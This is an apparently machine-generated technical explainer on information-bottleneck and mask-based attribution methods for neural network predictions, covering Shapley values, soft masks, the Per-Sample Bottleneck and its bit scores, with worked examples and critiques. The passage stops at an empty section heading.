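# Information-bottleneck and mask-based explanations of neural network predictions: fitting a mask to each example or training a network to predict it

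## Explaining a prediction by withholding information

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one prediction of a trained model. The parts, or features, may be pixels, words or the entries of a hidden layer, and the scores make up an attribution map. Information-bottleneck and mask-based attribution methods withhold some of the input, or some of what passes through a hidden layer, and look for the least information the model needs to make the same prediction. Some run a new search for each example, while others train a network to output the result directly.

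An early, simple experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but when the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that label dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. The regions where a network is most active can therefore differ from those its output depends on, and covering parts of the image tests this dependence while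 measuring activity does not.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) uses the term "erasure" for the whole class of methods that remove a word, a neuron or a representation and record the effect on the prediction.

Most models need a value for every feature (*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, 2023), so withholding a feature means choosing a value to replace it. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. Other common choices are blur, random noise and an average colour, but none of these is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of painting a region green, which may supply evidence of grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe".

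The dependence shows up even in a model with two inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take a model that multiplies x₁ by x₂, with both equal to 1. If the replacement values are (0, 0), the two features share the credit equally. If they are (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because replacing the first with 1 changes nothing. Neither answer is a mistake. They are answers to different comparisons, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this kind. (A photograph with a grey hole in it is also unlike anything in the training data, which makes trouble later for tests of masks.)

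### One feature at a time, or every subset

Leave-one-out is the form of erasure that takes the least compute. It scores a feature by the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output with that feature removed. Scoring one feature takes two passes through the model, and scoring all n features takes n + 1.

Leave-one-out goes badly wrong when evidence is redundant. Suppose that the output is 1 if either feature A or feature B is present, and 0 if both are missing. When both are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores both at zero, although together they account for the entire output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make this objection about language models, which have enough redundancy to tolerate the loss of some representations even when those representations matter. Such cases are easy to construct. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes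 an optimisation that produces inputs with two features, either of which alone gives the same output as both together, and uses them to check whether attribution methods divide the credit equally. Outside such constructed inputs, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) report in *TempShap* that one-at-a-time scores give too little credit to substitutable inputs in time-series forecasting.

The obvious remedy is to remove features in combination. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, considers every combination. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one by one. In the example above, A is added before B in half of the orders, so A and B each get ½, which seems right.

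Exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty features give about a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond twenty. One dataset used by Zhao and colleagues has 14 weather variables over 24 hours, which makes 336 cells and 2³³⁶ subsets, a number with 102 digits. An ordinary 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Zhao and colleagues instead average over randomly drawn feature orders, which takes 337 model evaluations per order and gives an unbiased estimate. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky caution that the error bounds on such estimates can be quite loose in practice.

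For many purposes, we can find one small subset of the input that is enough to produce the prediction, without dividing credit among all n features. This still requires searching through 2ⁿ candidate subsets, unless we reformulate the search.

### Soft masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, changed it by letting features be partly present. A mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the model receives

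masked input = m · x + (1 − m) · b,

where x is the original input and b the replacement value. An entry of 1 lets its feature through and an entry of 0 swaps it for b. If every entry is 0 or 1, the mask is just a subset. The values in between are what make the search tractable. The output of a differentiable network changes smoothly as the mask changes, so one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the output with respect to all n entries together, and gradient descent can adjust them jointly. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 such steps per image.

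Gradient descent is a local search, so it may not find the smallest possible mask. It can also find oddly patterned masks that disrupt the network's prediction without hiding any object, and most of the work in fitting a mask to one example is preventing this.

One can look for a mask with either of two aims. The first is to keep the prediction with as little of the input as possible, which Fong and Vedaldi call the preservation game:

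minimise λ · (sum of the entries of m) − f(masked input),

where f is the model's score for the class in question and λ sets the price of letting features through. The second, the deletion game, is to destroy the prediction by removing as little as possible:

minimise λ · (sum of the entries of 1 − m) + f(masked input).

The first finds features that are sufficient for the prediction, and the second finds features that are necessary for it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did something close to the second for text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), which shows minimal sets of words to erase from hotel reviews.

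The smallest region sufficient for a prediction often differs from the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which the sufficient region is tiny. It shows one seal, with parts of its face and whiskers, yet the classifier is still over 90% confident. The region that must be removed to destroy the prediction is much larger, because it has to include all the evidence for seals. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite tendency, with deletion generally involving fewer pixels than preservation.

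These findings are probably compatible. If either of two features is enough, as with A and B above, keeping one preserves the answer, but both must be removed to destroy it. If the model needs both, a preservation mask must keep both, while a deletion mask can remove just one. Several seals in one picture seem to fit the first case, and a single object that the classifier recognises from a combination of fine details seems closer to the second. Dabkowski and Gal responded by looking for a mask that does well at both preservation and deletion. A small preservation mask is weak evidence about what it leaves out, because a mask that keeps A and drops B can solve the preservation game whether or not the model ignored B.

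### Measuring information in bits

Both games penalize a mask by its size, but size is a poor proxy for information, which is what we want to restrict. A patch of blank sky incurs the same penalty as an equally large patch of face. Worse, when the replacement value is constant, reducing a pixel to a tenth of its strength hides nothing in principle, because a later layer could multiply it by ten. Penalizing information directly requires some definitions from information theory.

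Entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it. Let X be a pixel that is equally likely to be dark or bright. Its entropy is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Mutual information, written I(X;Z), is the amount by which observing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. It is zero only when X and Z are independent. Let Z be a noisy copy of the pixel X that agrees with it nine times in ten. After seeing Z, one is 90% sure of X, and the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits. So I(X;Z) ≈ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which is only a little over half of the information in X, even though the copy is right 90% of the time.

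Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q. It is the average under p of log₂(p/q); it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the pixel is bright, Z is bright with probability 0.9. Without knowledge of the pixel, Z is bright with probability 0.5. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is

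0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

A dark pixel gives the same figure by symmetry, so the average over X is again 0.531. This agreement holds in general because mutual information is the average divergence between the distribution of Z given the input and the overall distribution of Z. The identity is useful for explanation because the average has one term per input, and the term for a single image can serve as that image's score.

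The bottleneck methods use noise as the replacement value, and this noise is essential. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note that reversible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, which is the formal version of the point about the dimmed pixel. They also explain why mutual information is uninformative in many networks without randomness. Such a network can store the whole input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, so the mutual information between input and hidden layer is either the full entropy of the input or, for continuous inputs, infinite, whatever the weights are. Adding noise makes it finite and informative.

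### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, were after a definition of relevant information. Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, and someone who cares only about the words can throw the rest away; someone who wants to identify the speaker cannot. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable Y, which one must specify. Given Y, they look for a compressed representation Z of the signal X that keeps information about Y and as little as possible about X. In the form that later work on neural networks uses, the objective is

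max I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

The first term alone would be useless, because Z = X, a full copy of the input, maximises it. The second term penalises every bit taken from the input, and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β lets less information through. In the original formulation, Tishby and colleagues attach β to the other term, so a larger β keeps more information.

One can compute these quantities when the variables are discrete or jointly Gaussian, but generally not for images and deep networks. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) uses two approximations instead. It replaces the true distribution of labels given Z with the output of a second network, q(y|z), which can only lower the estimate of I(Y;Z). It also replaces the overall distribution of Z with a simple fixed one, r(z), such as a standard Gaussian, which can only raise the estimate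 of I(X;Z).

The noisy pixel shows the second effect. Suppose one wrongly assumes that Z is bright 70% of the time. The average divergence then comes to 0.657 bits in place of 0.531, and the surplus of 0.126 is exactly the divergence between the true distribution of Z and the assumed one. A bad guess overstates the information and never understates it. With both replacements in place, training minimises, on average over examples,

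−log q(y|z) + β · KL[p(Z|x) ‖ r(Z)],

an ordinary classification loss plus a charge for information.

Alemi and colleagues trained such a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its test error was 1.13%, against 1.38% for a comparable network without the bottleneck. The best models passed between 10 and 100 bits about each image. When β rose above roughly 0.01, the error increased sharply as the information in Z fell below log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too little to tell ten digits apart.

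The work described so far uses the information-bottleneck objective to train a better classifier. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses it to explain the predictions of a network that is already trained. The method inserts a bottleneck into the network, keeps the network's weights fixed, and uses a mask to set how much of each activation is replaced by noise. The classification loss preserves the prediction, while a second term penalizes the information that passes through the bottleneck. The value of this penalty at each location, measured in bits, gives the attribution map.

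### A search for each example, or one trained network

The objective does not specify how to obtain the mask. A per-sample method optimises the mask from scratch for each example, so later explanations take as much computation as the first.

An amortised method trains an explainer network once, on many examples, to output masks that do well on the objective. The network then produces a mask for a new example in one pass, without searching for it.

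The word "amortized" comes from variational inference, which approximates the distribution of the hidden variables behind each data point. One can fit the parameters of the approximation separately for every point, or train a single encoder network to output them for any point, which spreads the computation used in training over all later uses. The variational autoencoder, a well-known generative model, uses a trained encoder. Alemi and colleagues also use one, and they show that the variational autoencoder is a special case of an unsupervised version of their bottleneck with β fixed at 1.

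Either way, a model has to make a prediction from the masked input. This can be the fixed model being explained or a second model trained for the purpose, and the choice affects what the mask explains.

Amortising the search by training a network to predict masks makes explanations faster to produce. Dabkowski and Gal say the iterative search takes more than 100 steps per image, while their trained masking network needs one forward pass. They also claim that the network produces better masks, because a mask fitted to a single image overfits to it, whereas it is harder for a network trained on many images to learn tricks that work on only one. However, a shared network may miss features peculiar to a particular image.

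## The noise bottleneck and its score in bits

Schulz and colleagues insert their bottleneck after one hidden layer of a trained image classifier. They test it on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two widely used networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. A hidden layer in these networks is a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one learned pattern, such as an edge or a texture, and each position in the grid corresponds to a region of the photograph. Here, a feature is the activation of one channel at one position. The layer they chose in VGG-16 has 512 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, which makes 401,408 features, and the mask has one entry λ for each.

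The bottleneck replaces each activation R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise from a Gaussian distribution with the feature's own mean μ and variance σ². This is the soft mask described earlier, with noise as the replacement value. The method needs μ and σ for every feature, which one estimates by running ordinary images through the network. The documentation of *IBA.pytorch*, the software package for the method, suggests about 10,000 images.

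### Why the signal fades as the noise rises

Lowering λ adds noise and also damps the signal. Schulz and colleagues include the damping so that the layers after the bottleneck receive inputs of the usual magnitude and variance. Damping alone would hide nothing, as with the dimmed pixel earlier. Without damping, letting through only 0.01 bits of a Gaussian feature would take noise with a standard deviation about 8.5 times the feature's own. The later layers learned their weights on activations in the normal range, so if the output then changed, we could not tell whether the missing information or the extreme values had changed it. With damping, λ ≈ 0.106 lets through the same 0.01 bits, and Z has a standard deviation of 0.90σ.

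Z matches the mean and variance of the original activations only approximately. Even if λ is constant, Z has variance [λ² + (1 − λ)²]σ², which equals σ² at λ = 0 and λ = 1 but only σ²/2 at λ = 0.5. In practice the mask varies with the image, so it can correlate with the activations, and Schulz and colleagues show in an appendix that this also shifts the mean of Z. The noise is also independent from feature to feature, while real activations at neighbouring positions tend to be correlated. A heavily masked layer therefore still differs from anything a real photograph produces, though much less than it would with undamped noise.

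### Bounding the information

The goal is to restrict I(R;Z), the information that Z still carries about R. This equals the average divergence between P(Z|R), the distribution of Z given the activation, and P(Z), the distribution of Z overall. P(Z|R) is easy to compute because, when R has the value r, Z is Gaussian with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. P(Z) is intractable because it requires averaging over every activation pattern that the layer can produce.

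Schulz and colleagues therefore replace P(Z) with a simple distribution Q(Z), in which every feature is an independent Gaussian with its own μ and σ². The derivation follows the one by Alemi and colleagues. Write the mutual information as an average over pairs of r and z:

I(R;Z) = E[log p(z|r)/p(z)].

Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits this into two averages:

I(R;Z) = E[log p(z|r)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/p(z)].

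The first average is the divergence of P(Z|R) from Q(Z), averaged over R. The second involves only z, and it is the negative of another divergence, so

I(R;Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

Since a divergence is never negative, dropping the last term gives the bound:

I(R;Z) ≤ E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))].

(The main text of the paper prints the last divergence with P and Q the wrong way round. The appendix has it right, and the bound is the same.)

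For a single Gaussian feature with λ fixed at 0.5, the dropped term is 0.14 bits. Signal and noise then have equal variance, so the true mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits, while the bound gives 0.64 bits. The difference is the divergence between the true distribution of Z, which has variance ½σ², and the assumed one, which has variance σ².

The loss that the mask has to minimise is

cross-entropy + β · (information term),

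where the information term is the divergence from Q(Z), summed over all features. The cross-entropy is −log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen class when its later layers work from Z. The remaining layers of the fixed classifier thus take the place of the second network that Alemi and colleagues train, and nothing about them adapts to the noise.

Fixing the classifier's weights affects what the first term measures. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show that the gap between I(Y;Z) and the quantity that cross-entropy captures is exactly the average divergence between the true distribution of labels given Z and the classifier's output. In ordinary training this gap shrinks as the network learns, but with fixed weights it cannot shrink that way. This is probably an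 advantage for explanation, since information in Z that this classifier cannot use should not count. Zhang and colleagues also prove that minimising cross-entropy maximises I(Y;Z) under assumptions that limit the analysis to inputs close to the one being explained.

Schulz and colleagues state β as a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of features, so β = 10/k adds ten times the average information per feature to the loss. In their experiments with ResNet-50, where they fitted a mask to each image, raising β from 1/k to 10/k and then 100/k cut the average information per feature from 0.248 to 0.098 and then 0.019. The masked classifier got 100%, 98.4% and 42.7% of images right at these settings, compared with 76.0% for the original classifier without a mask. The masked classifier can do better because the loss includes the correct label, so fitting the mask can suppress evidence for other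 classes.

### The cost of one feature

Both distributions in the information term are Gaussian, and the divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula. For one with mean m₁ and variance v₁ relative to another with m₂ and v₂, it is

½ [ln(v₂/v₁) + v₁/v₂ + (m₁ − m₂)²/v₂ − 1].

In the bottleneck, v₁/v₂ = (1 − λ)² and m₁ − m₂ = λ(r − μ). Let s = (r − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the activation differs from its mean. The cost of one feature is then

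−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²s²] − ½.

Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits. For λ = 0.5 and s = 2, the terms are 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 1) − 0.5 = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. Other values, in bits:

| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| λ = 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.94 |

The score in bits depends on both the mask and how far the activation is from its mean. With λ = 0.5, an activation two standard deviations from its mean scores more than twice as high as one exactly at its mean. A map of bits can therefore look different from a map of the mask. An activation at its mean still has a nonzero score, because even a noisy copy of it narrows down the possible values.

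For small λ the score is roughly λ²(1 + s²/2) nats, so halving λ divides it by about four. The score grows without limit as λ approaches 1, because a continuous activation with no noise carries infinitely many bits. Features that vary very little cause practical problems, because a tiny σ makes s enormous. *IBA.pytorch* sets a floor of 0.01 on the standard deviation by default.

To get an attribution map, Schulz and colleagues add up the bits for all channels at each position of the grid. If a position had just three channels, with the 1.18, 0.46 and 0.04 bits from the table, its score would be 1.68 bits. They then interpolate the 28 × 28 grid to the size of the image. The scores are never negative, so the map cannot mark evidence against a class. Such evidence can only show up as a low score, if the mask suppresses it.

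### A factor of two in the published numbers

One number in the paper does not match its printed equation. The search starts with every λ at about 0.993, which lets almost everything through. Schulz and colleagues report an average information term of 2.500 per feature at the start. The average of s² across many images is 1 by definition, so the formula above gives 5.00 nats, or 7.21 bits.

The reported value does fit a slightly different layer. Suppose that the noise has variance (1 − λ)σ² where the equation implies (1 − λ)²σ². The cost becomes

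½[−ln(1 − λ) + (1 − λ) + λ²s² − 1],

which at the starting value is 2.500 nats, a match to three decimals. The documentation of *IBA.pytorch* lists the same starting value and also computes this quantity in nats, so a different unit or starting point does not seem to explain the gap. The average would also halve if exactly half of the features contributed nothing, but it would take a coincidence to land on 2.500 that way. The likeliest explanation is that the code behind the published table scaled the variance of the noise by 1 − λ, and not its standard deviation. This is an inference from a single number, though a rather precise one. Zhang and colleagues use the squared version, and their own formula for the divergence reduces to the one in the previous section when the extra mask in their method is zero.

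Both versions are valid noise layers and give an upper bound, but switching between them does not change all scores by the same factor. With λ = 0.5, moving from the printed equation to the alternative lowers the score from 1.18 to 0.86 bits when s = 2, and from 0.46 to 0.14 bits when s = 0. The switch can also reverse the ranking of two features. A feature with λ = 0.5 and s = 0 scores higher than one with λ = 0.3 and s = 2 under the printed equation (0.46 against 0.41 bits), but lower under the alternative (0.14 against 0.30 bits). Comparing bits from two implementations therefore requires first checking which version each one's code uses.

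### How inflated the bits are

Schulz and colleagues present scoring in bits as a main advantage of their method. Most attribution scores have no unit, whereas bits provide what they call an "absolute frame of reference" for comparing models, inputs and regions. In their example photograph of monkeys, the faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores close to zero.

The totals are surprisingly large, however. At β = 10/k the average for ResNet-50 is 0.098 nats per feature. The bottleneck layer there also has 401,408 features, so the whole image comes to about 57,000 bits, or 1.1 bits per pixel. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. Some of this difference is legitimate, because the bottleneck sits well before the end of the network and has to pass the visual evidence from which later layers work out the class. That evidence takes more bits than the class itself. Still, 57,000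 bits is a lot for one label, and the independence assumption must account for a good part of the total.

In an extreme case, all 512 channels at one position have exactly the same Gaussian activation, each with its own noise and λ = 0.5. Each channel adds 0.64 bits to the sum over channels, for a total of 327 bits. But the channels are noisy copies of one number, so the true mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + 512) ≈ 4.5 bits, and the estimate is more than 70 times too high. Real channels overlap but are not identical, so the actual inflation is presumably far smaller.

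Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that independence will generally not hold, and point out that the resulting error can only be an overestimate. That is true of the average, but it is less reassuring for comparisons. If one region has 3 bits per pixel and another has 1, and each figure is an upper bound that may be too high by an unknown amount, we cannot conclude that the first region provides three times as much information, or even that it provides more. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because their layers may differ in how much their channels overlap.

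The overestimation can also distort the mask, because the optimisation penalises the overestimated amount of information. Schulz and colleagues justify the Gaussian form of Q(Z) by noting that activations after linear or convolutional layers tend to be roughly Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable for deep layers but increasingly wrong for layers closer to the input. Using a photograph in which the relevant object is a broom, they moved the bottleneck in VGG-16 back step by step from the layer that Schulz and colleagues use to the first layer. At the first layer, the information was spread almost evenly over the image, and the broom had almost disappeared from the map. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overestimated information term, which leads the optimisation to mask more features with noise.

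### What zero bits guarantee

Suppose an attribution map for a photograph of a locomotive highlights only the tracks. With most methods, a low score for the locomotive does not guarantee that the classifier does not need it. Schulz and colleagues claim that their method guarantees that if a region scores zero bits, the network does not need it to classify the image correctly.

The argument is sound for a score of exactly zero. A feature's score is zero only if λ = 0. Z is then pure noise, so the later layers receive no information about that activation, and the classifier still gives the right answer. This argument does not rely on the upper bound, which holds on average over many inputs, whereas a map shows only one.

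The score can be too low for a single input. In the Gaussian example with λ = 0.5, the estimate exceeds the true mutual information by 0.14 bits on average. But for an input with s = 2, the true term in the average is 1.58 bits and the estimate is only 1.18. For s = 0, the estimate is too high, at 0.46 bits compared with a true value of 0.14. So the scores on one map are not upper bounds for that image, although the paper's conclusion describes them as an upper bound on what each region provides.

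In practice no feature scores exactly zero either, because the method obtains λ from a sigmoid function, whose output is always above 0. The paper's abstract accordingly extends the guarantee to regions that score "close to zero". But small amounts of information add up across channels. If all 512 channels at one position have λ = 0.1 and s = 1, the position scores 11 bits, which would in principle be enough to identify the class. Because each position of the grid covers 64 pixels, this is only 0.18 bits per pixel, near the bottom of a colour scale that runs to 3. A direct check is to set the low-scoring entries of the mask to zero, run the classifier again and see whether the prediction changes.

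The masked network must also classify an image correctly before a zero on the map can show what a correct classification doesn't need. At β = 100/k, the masked ResNet-50 did so on only 42.7% of images.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee applies to the classifier with noise added. It shows that the classifier can do without a region, but the classifier may still have used that region when it processed the original image. With the redundant features A and B from earlier, B can score zero bits even though it contributed as much as A to the original output. Schulz and colleagues write in their introduction that areas with zero bits "are not used", but they correctly concede in their description of the method that the network might still use such an area when there is no noise.

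This seems to happen often. With β = 10/k, the masked ResNet-50 classified 98.4% of images correctly, against 76.0% without a mask, so the mask corrected the classifier's answer on more than a fifth of the images. The mask can only withhold features, not strengthen any activation, so the features it withheld must have contributed to the mistakes. The map scores these features low even though they mattered a great deal to the original prediction. Someone who wants to know why the classifier made a mistake should use the predicted class as the target, not the correct one.

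A region that scores zero on the map may still be used, for two further reasons. First, the mask depends on the image, so its shape can in principle carry information about the class even where every λ is zero. This risk is greater when a trained network produces the mask. Second, the guarantee applies to positions in the hidden layer, not to pixels. In VGG-16, each position in that layer depends on a 60 × 60 pixel patch of the image, and neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, so a pixel away from the edges feeds into at least 49 positions. Pixels beneath a zero-bit position can therefore still influence the prediction through the positions around it.

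## Fitting a mask to one example

The early per-sample methods masked pixels or words and penalised the size or roughness of the mask. Problems with these methods explain several choices in the bottleneck method that followed.

### Keeping the search away from artefacts

When Fong and Vedaldi minimised objectives like that of the deletion game, gradient descent sometimes added patterns to the image instead of removing the object. One mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. Another left a pole in place and put sharp patterns in the sky. Such patterns almost never occur in natural photographs, so they show little about how the classifier handles ordinary input. Masks that used noise or flat colour produced these patterns more easily than masks that used blur, because noise and flat colour allow sharp colour contrasts.

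Fong and Vedaldi therefore extended the objective to

minimise λ₁ · (sum of the entries of 1 − m) + λ₂ · (roughness of m) + average of f(masked input) over small shifts.

The roughness term adds up the cubes of the differences between neighbouring entries. A jump from 0 to 1 in a single step adds 1 to the term, while the same rise spread over ten steps adds 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01, so the term penalises fine patterns much more than gentle edges. The method also shifts the image a few pixels relative to the mask at each optimisation step, which penalises any pattern that works in only one exact position. The mask has only 28 × 28 entries, and the method enlarges it eightfold and blurs it before applying it to the image.

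To check that the masks mark regions and not artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi reduced them to on-or-off shapes and applied these to 5,000 images. They had fitted the masks using only blur, but the class scores also fell quickly when they filled the regions with noise or a constant colour. One mask exposed a questionable association between spoons and the class "chocolate sauce". It highlighted the spoon in a photograph with that label, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce did. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars.

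However, the penalties on size and roughness favour well-formed masks that cover easily visible objects, and the method did poorly when the object was very small.

### Fixing the size of the mask

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that class score, mask size and roughness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and it is unclear how to compare them. They remove the trade-off by fixing the mask's area in advance, as a fraction a of the n pixels:

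maximise f(masked input) over smooth masks whose entries sum to a · n.

To enforce the area, they sort the entries of the mask from smallest to largest and penalise the squared distance to a list of (1 − a)n zeros followed by a·n ones. For example, with four pixels and a = 0.5, a mask with entries 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 sorts to 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, and its squared distance to 0, 0, 1, 1 is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.15. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has nearly the same total but a squared distance of 1. The penalty therefore fixes the area and pushes the entries towards 0 or 1. They make the penalty's weight as large as possible without causing numerical problems, and beyond a certain point its exact value hardly affects the mask.

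To keep the mask smooth, Fong and colleagues replace each entry with the largest of the nearby values, after multiplying each value by a weight that falls with distance. An entry of 1 stays at 1, and the mask cannot change faster than the weights do. Ordinary blurring would instead average each entry with its neighbours, making an isolated 1 much smaller.

They fit separate masks covering 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image, with 1,600 steps for each mask and 9,600 in total. They use the term "extremal perturbation" for the smallest of these masks that scores at least as high as the original image. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image produced a higher score than the whole image, and removing about 20% reduced the score to roughly that of a completely blurred image. On 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score rose with every increase in area up to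 the extremal area.

Fong and colleagues argue that an extremal mask gives information about every smaller mask, since no smaller mask reaches the same score. This holds only for masks in their smooth family, and only if the search finds the best mask at each area, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The "smallest" area is also a rather coarse estimate, because it is chosen from six options.

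### Noise for each word

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, replaced the mask with noise of adjustable strength. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a vector of K numbers. Guan and colleagues add Gaussian noise ε to the embeddings, with a separate standard deviation σᵢ for each word i, and look for the most noise that leaves a chosen hidden state s almost unchanged:

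minimise Σᵢ (−ln σᵢ) + (1/Kγ) · average of ‖Φ(x + ε) − s‖² / V.

Φ is the part of the model that computes the hidden state, V is the variance of that state, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards noise on every word, and the second penalises any change in the hidden state. In the sentence "It is very funny!", the optimisation can add a lot of noise to "It" but little to "funny".

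In the simplest case, each embedding is a single number and the hidden state is a weighted sum of the embeddings, with weight aᵢ for word i. The average squared change is then the sum of aᵢ²σᵢ², and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives σᵢ² = γV/(2aᵢ²). A word with three times the weight gets noise with a third of the standard deviation. In this linear case, the noise therefore measures how sensitive the hidden state is to each word and doesn't depend on the value of the word's embedding.

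The score for a word is the entropy of its noise, (K/2) ln(2πe) + K ln σᵢ. It estimates how much information about the word the hidden state has discarded. Doubling σᵢ adds K bits, or 768 bits for an embedding of 768 numbers. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) applies the same measure to images, with a separate σ for each pixel.

Guan and colleagues can compare layers and models because the second term preserves a hidden state rather than a class. They trained several versions of a Transformer, a common type of language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and varied the penalty on large weights. Under the strongest penalty, the last hidden layer encoded only the word "rare" from an example sentence. When the penalty was halved, the layer also encoded "charm". Guan and colleagues suggest that this loss of information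 may explain why the heavily penalised versions were less accurate.

However, the method adds noise without damping the signal, so a large σᵢ moves an embedding far outside its usual range. The bottleneck's mixing formula avoids this problem.

### The Per-Sample Bottleneck

Schulz and colleagues call the per-sample version of their method the Per-Sample Bottleneck. It minimises the loss from the previous section, cross-entropy plus β times the information term, for one image. Gradient descent could push the mask entries outside the range from 0 to 1, so the method adjusts unrestricted numbers α and computes the mask from them:

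λ = blur(sigmoid(α)).

There is one α for each feature, and the full procedure is as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Set every α to 5, which makes every λ about 0.993.
3. Make ten copies of the activations, mix each with fresh noise according to λ, and run the later layers on all ten.
4. Average the loss over the copies and change α by one step of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1.
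5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten updates, then compute the information cost of each feature and add up the channels at each position.

One map therefore takes 10 × 10 = 100 evaluations of the network. Averaging over the ten copies, each with independent noise, cuts the random error in each update's gradient by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Ten updates are far fewer than the 300 or 1,600 of the earlier methods, but the learning rate is high. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so one update moves an entry by roughly the learning rate at most. Ten updates can therefore move α from 5 to about −5, which lowers λ from 0.993 to 0.007, nearly its whole useful range.

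Because the mask starts almost open, the first updates should add noise almost everywhere. At α = 5 the sigmoid's slope is only 0.007, so the classification term responds very weakly to changes in α, but under the printed formula the information term falls by about 1 nat per feature when α drops from 5 to 4. Once the noise starts to damage the prediction, the classification term counteracts it in the features that the later layers need.

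Schulz and colleagues used a grid search to choose the learning rate, the number of updates, β and the amount of blur. They kept the settings that did best on a benchmark that removes parts of the image in order of their scores. Because these settings were tuned on that benchmark with ImageNet classifiers, a different model or kind of input may need others.

### Why the mask turns into a grid

Without the blur, the mask breaks up into a regular grid. Schulz and colleagues trace this to layers that don't use all of their input. A layer with 1 × 1 filters and a stride of 2, for example, uses only every second position in each direction, so it skips three-quarters of them. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest activation in each small block. The optimisation can fill positions that later layers don't use with noise without affecting the prediction.

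The grid is partly accurate, because some positions in the layer do matter less than their neighbours. But it does little to show a viewer whether a face or a tree in the photograph mattered. Blurring the mask makes neighbouring entries rise and fall together. Unlike blurring the finished map, blurring during the optimisation also averages the gradients, so the search has to find a smooth mask. Schulz and colleagues add that smoothing reduces overfitting to small areas.

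Their blur is an ordinary Gaussian average, though, so it has the weakness that Fong and colleagues avoid by taking a maximum. With the default standard deviation of one grid position, a single fully open entry surrounded by closed ones gets λ ≈ 0.16, and its four nearest neighbours get about 0.10. Even a fully open 5 × 5 patch, which in VGG-16 spans about 40 pixels of the photograph, reaches only 0.98 at its centre. The method can therefore pass a small detail at full strength only by opening its surroundings too, and some of the bits of information that the map shows around an important spot come from the blur.

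### What β does to the map

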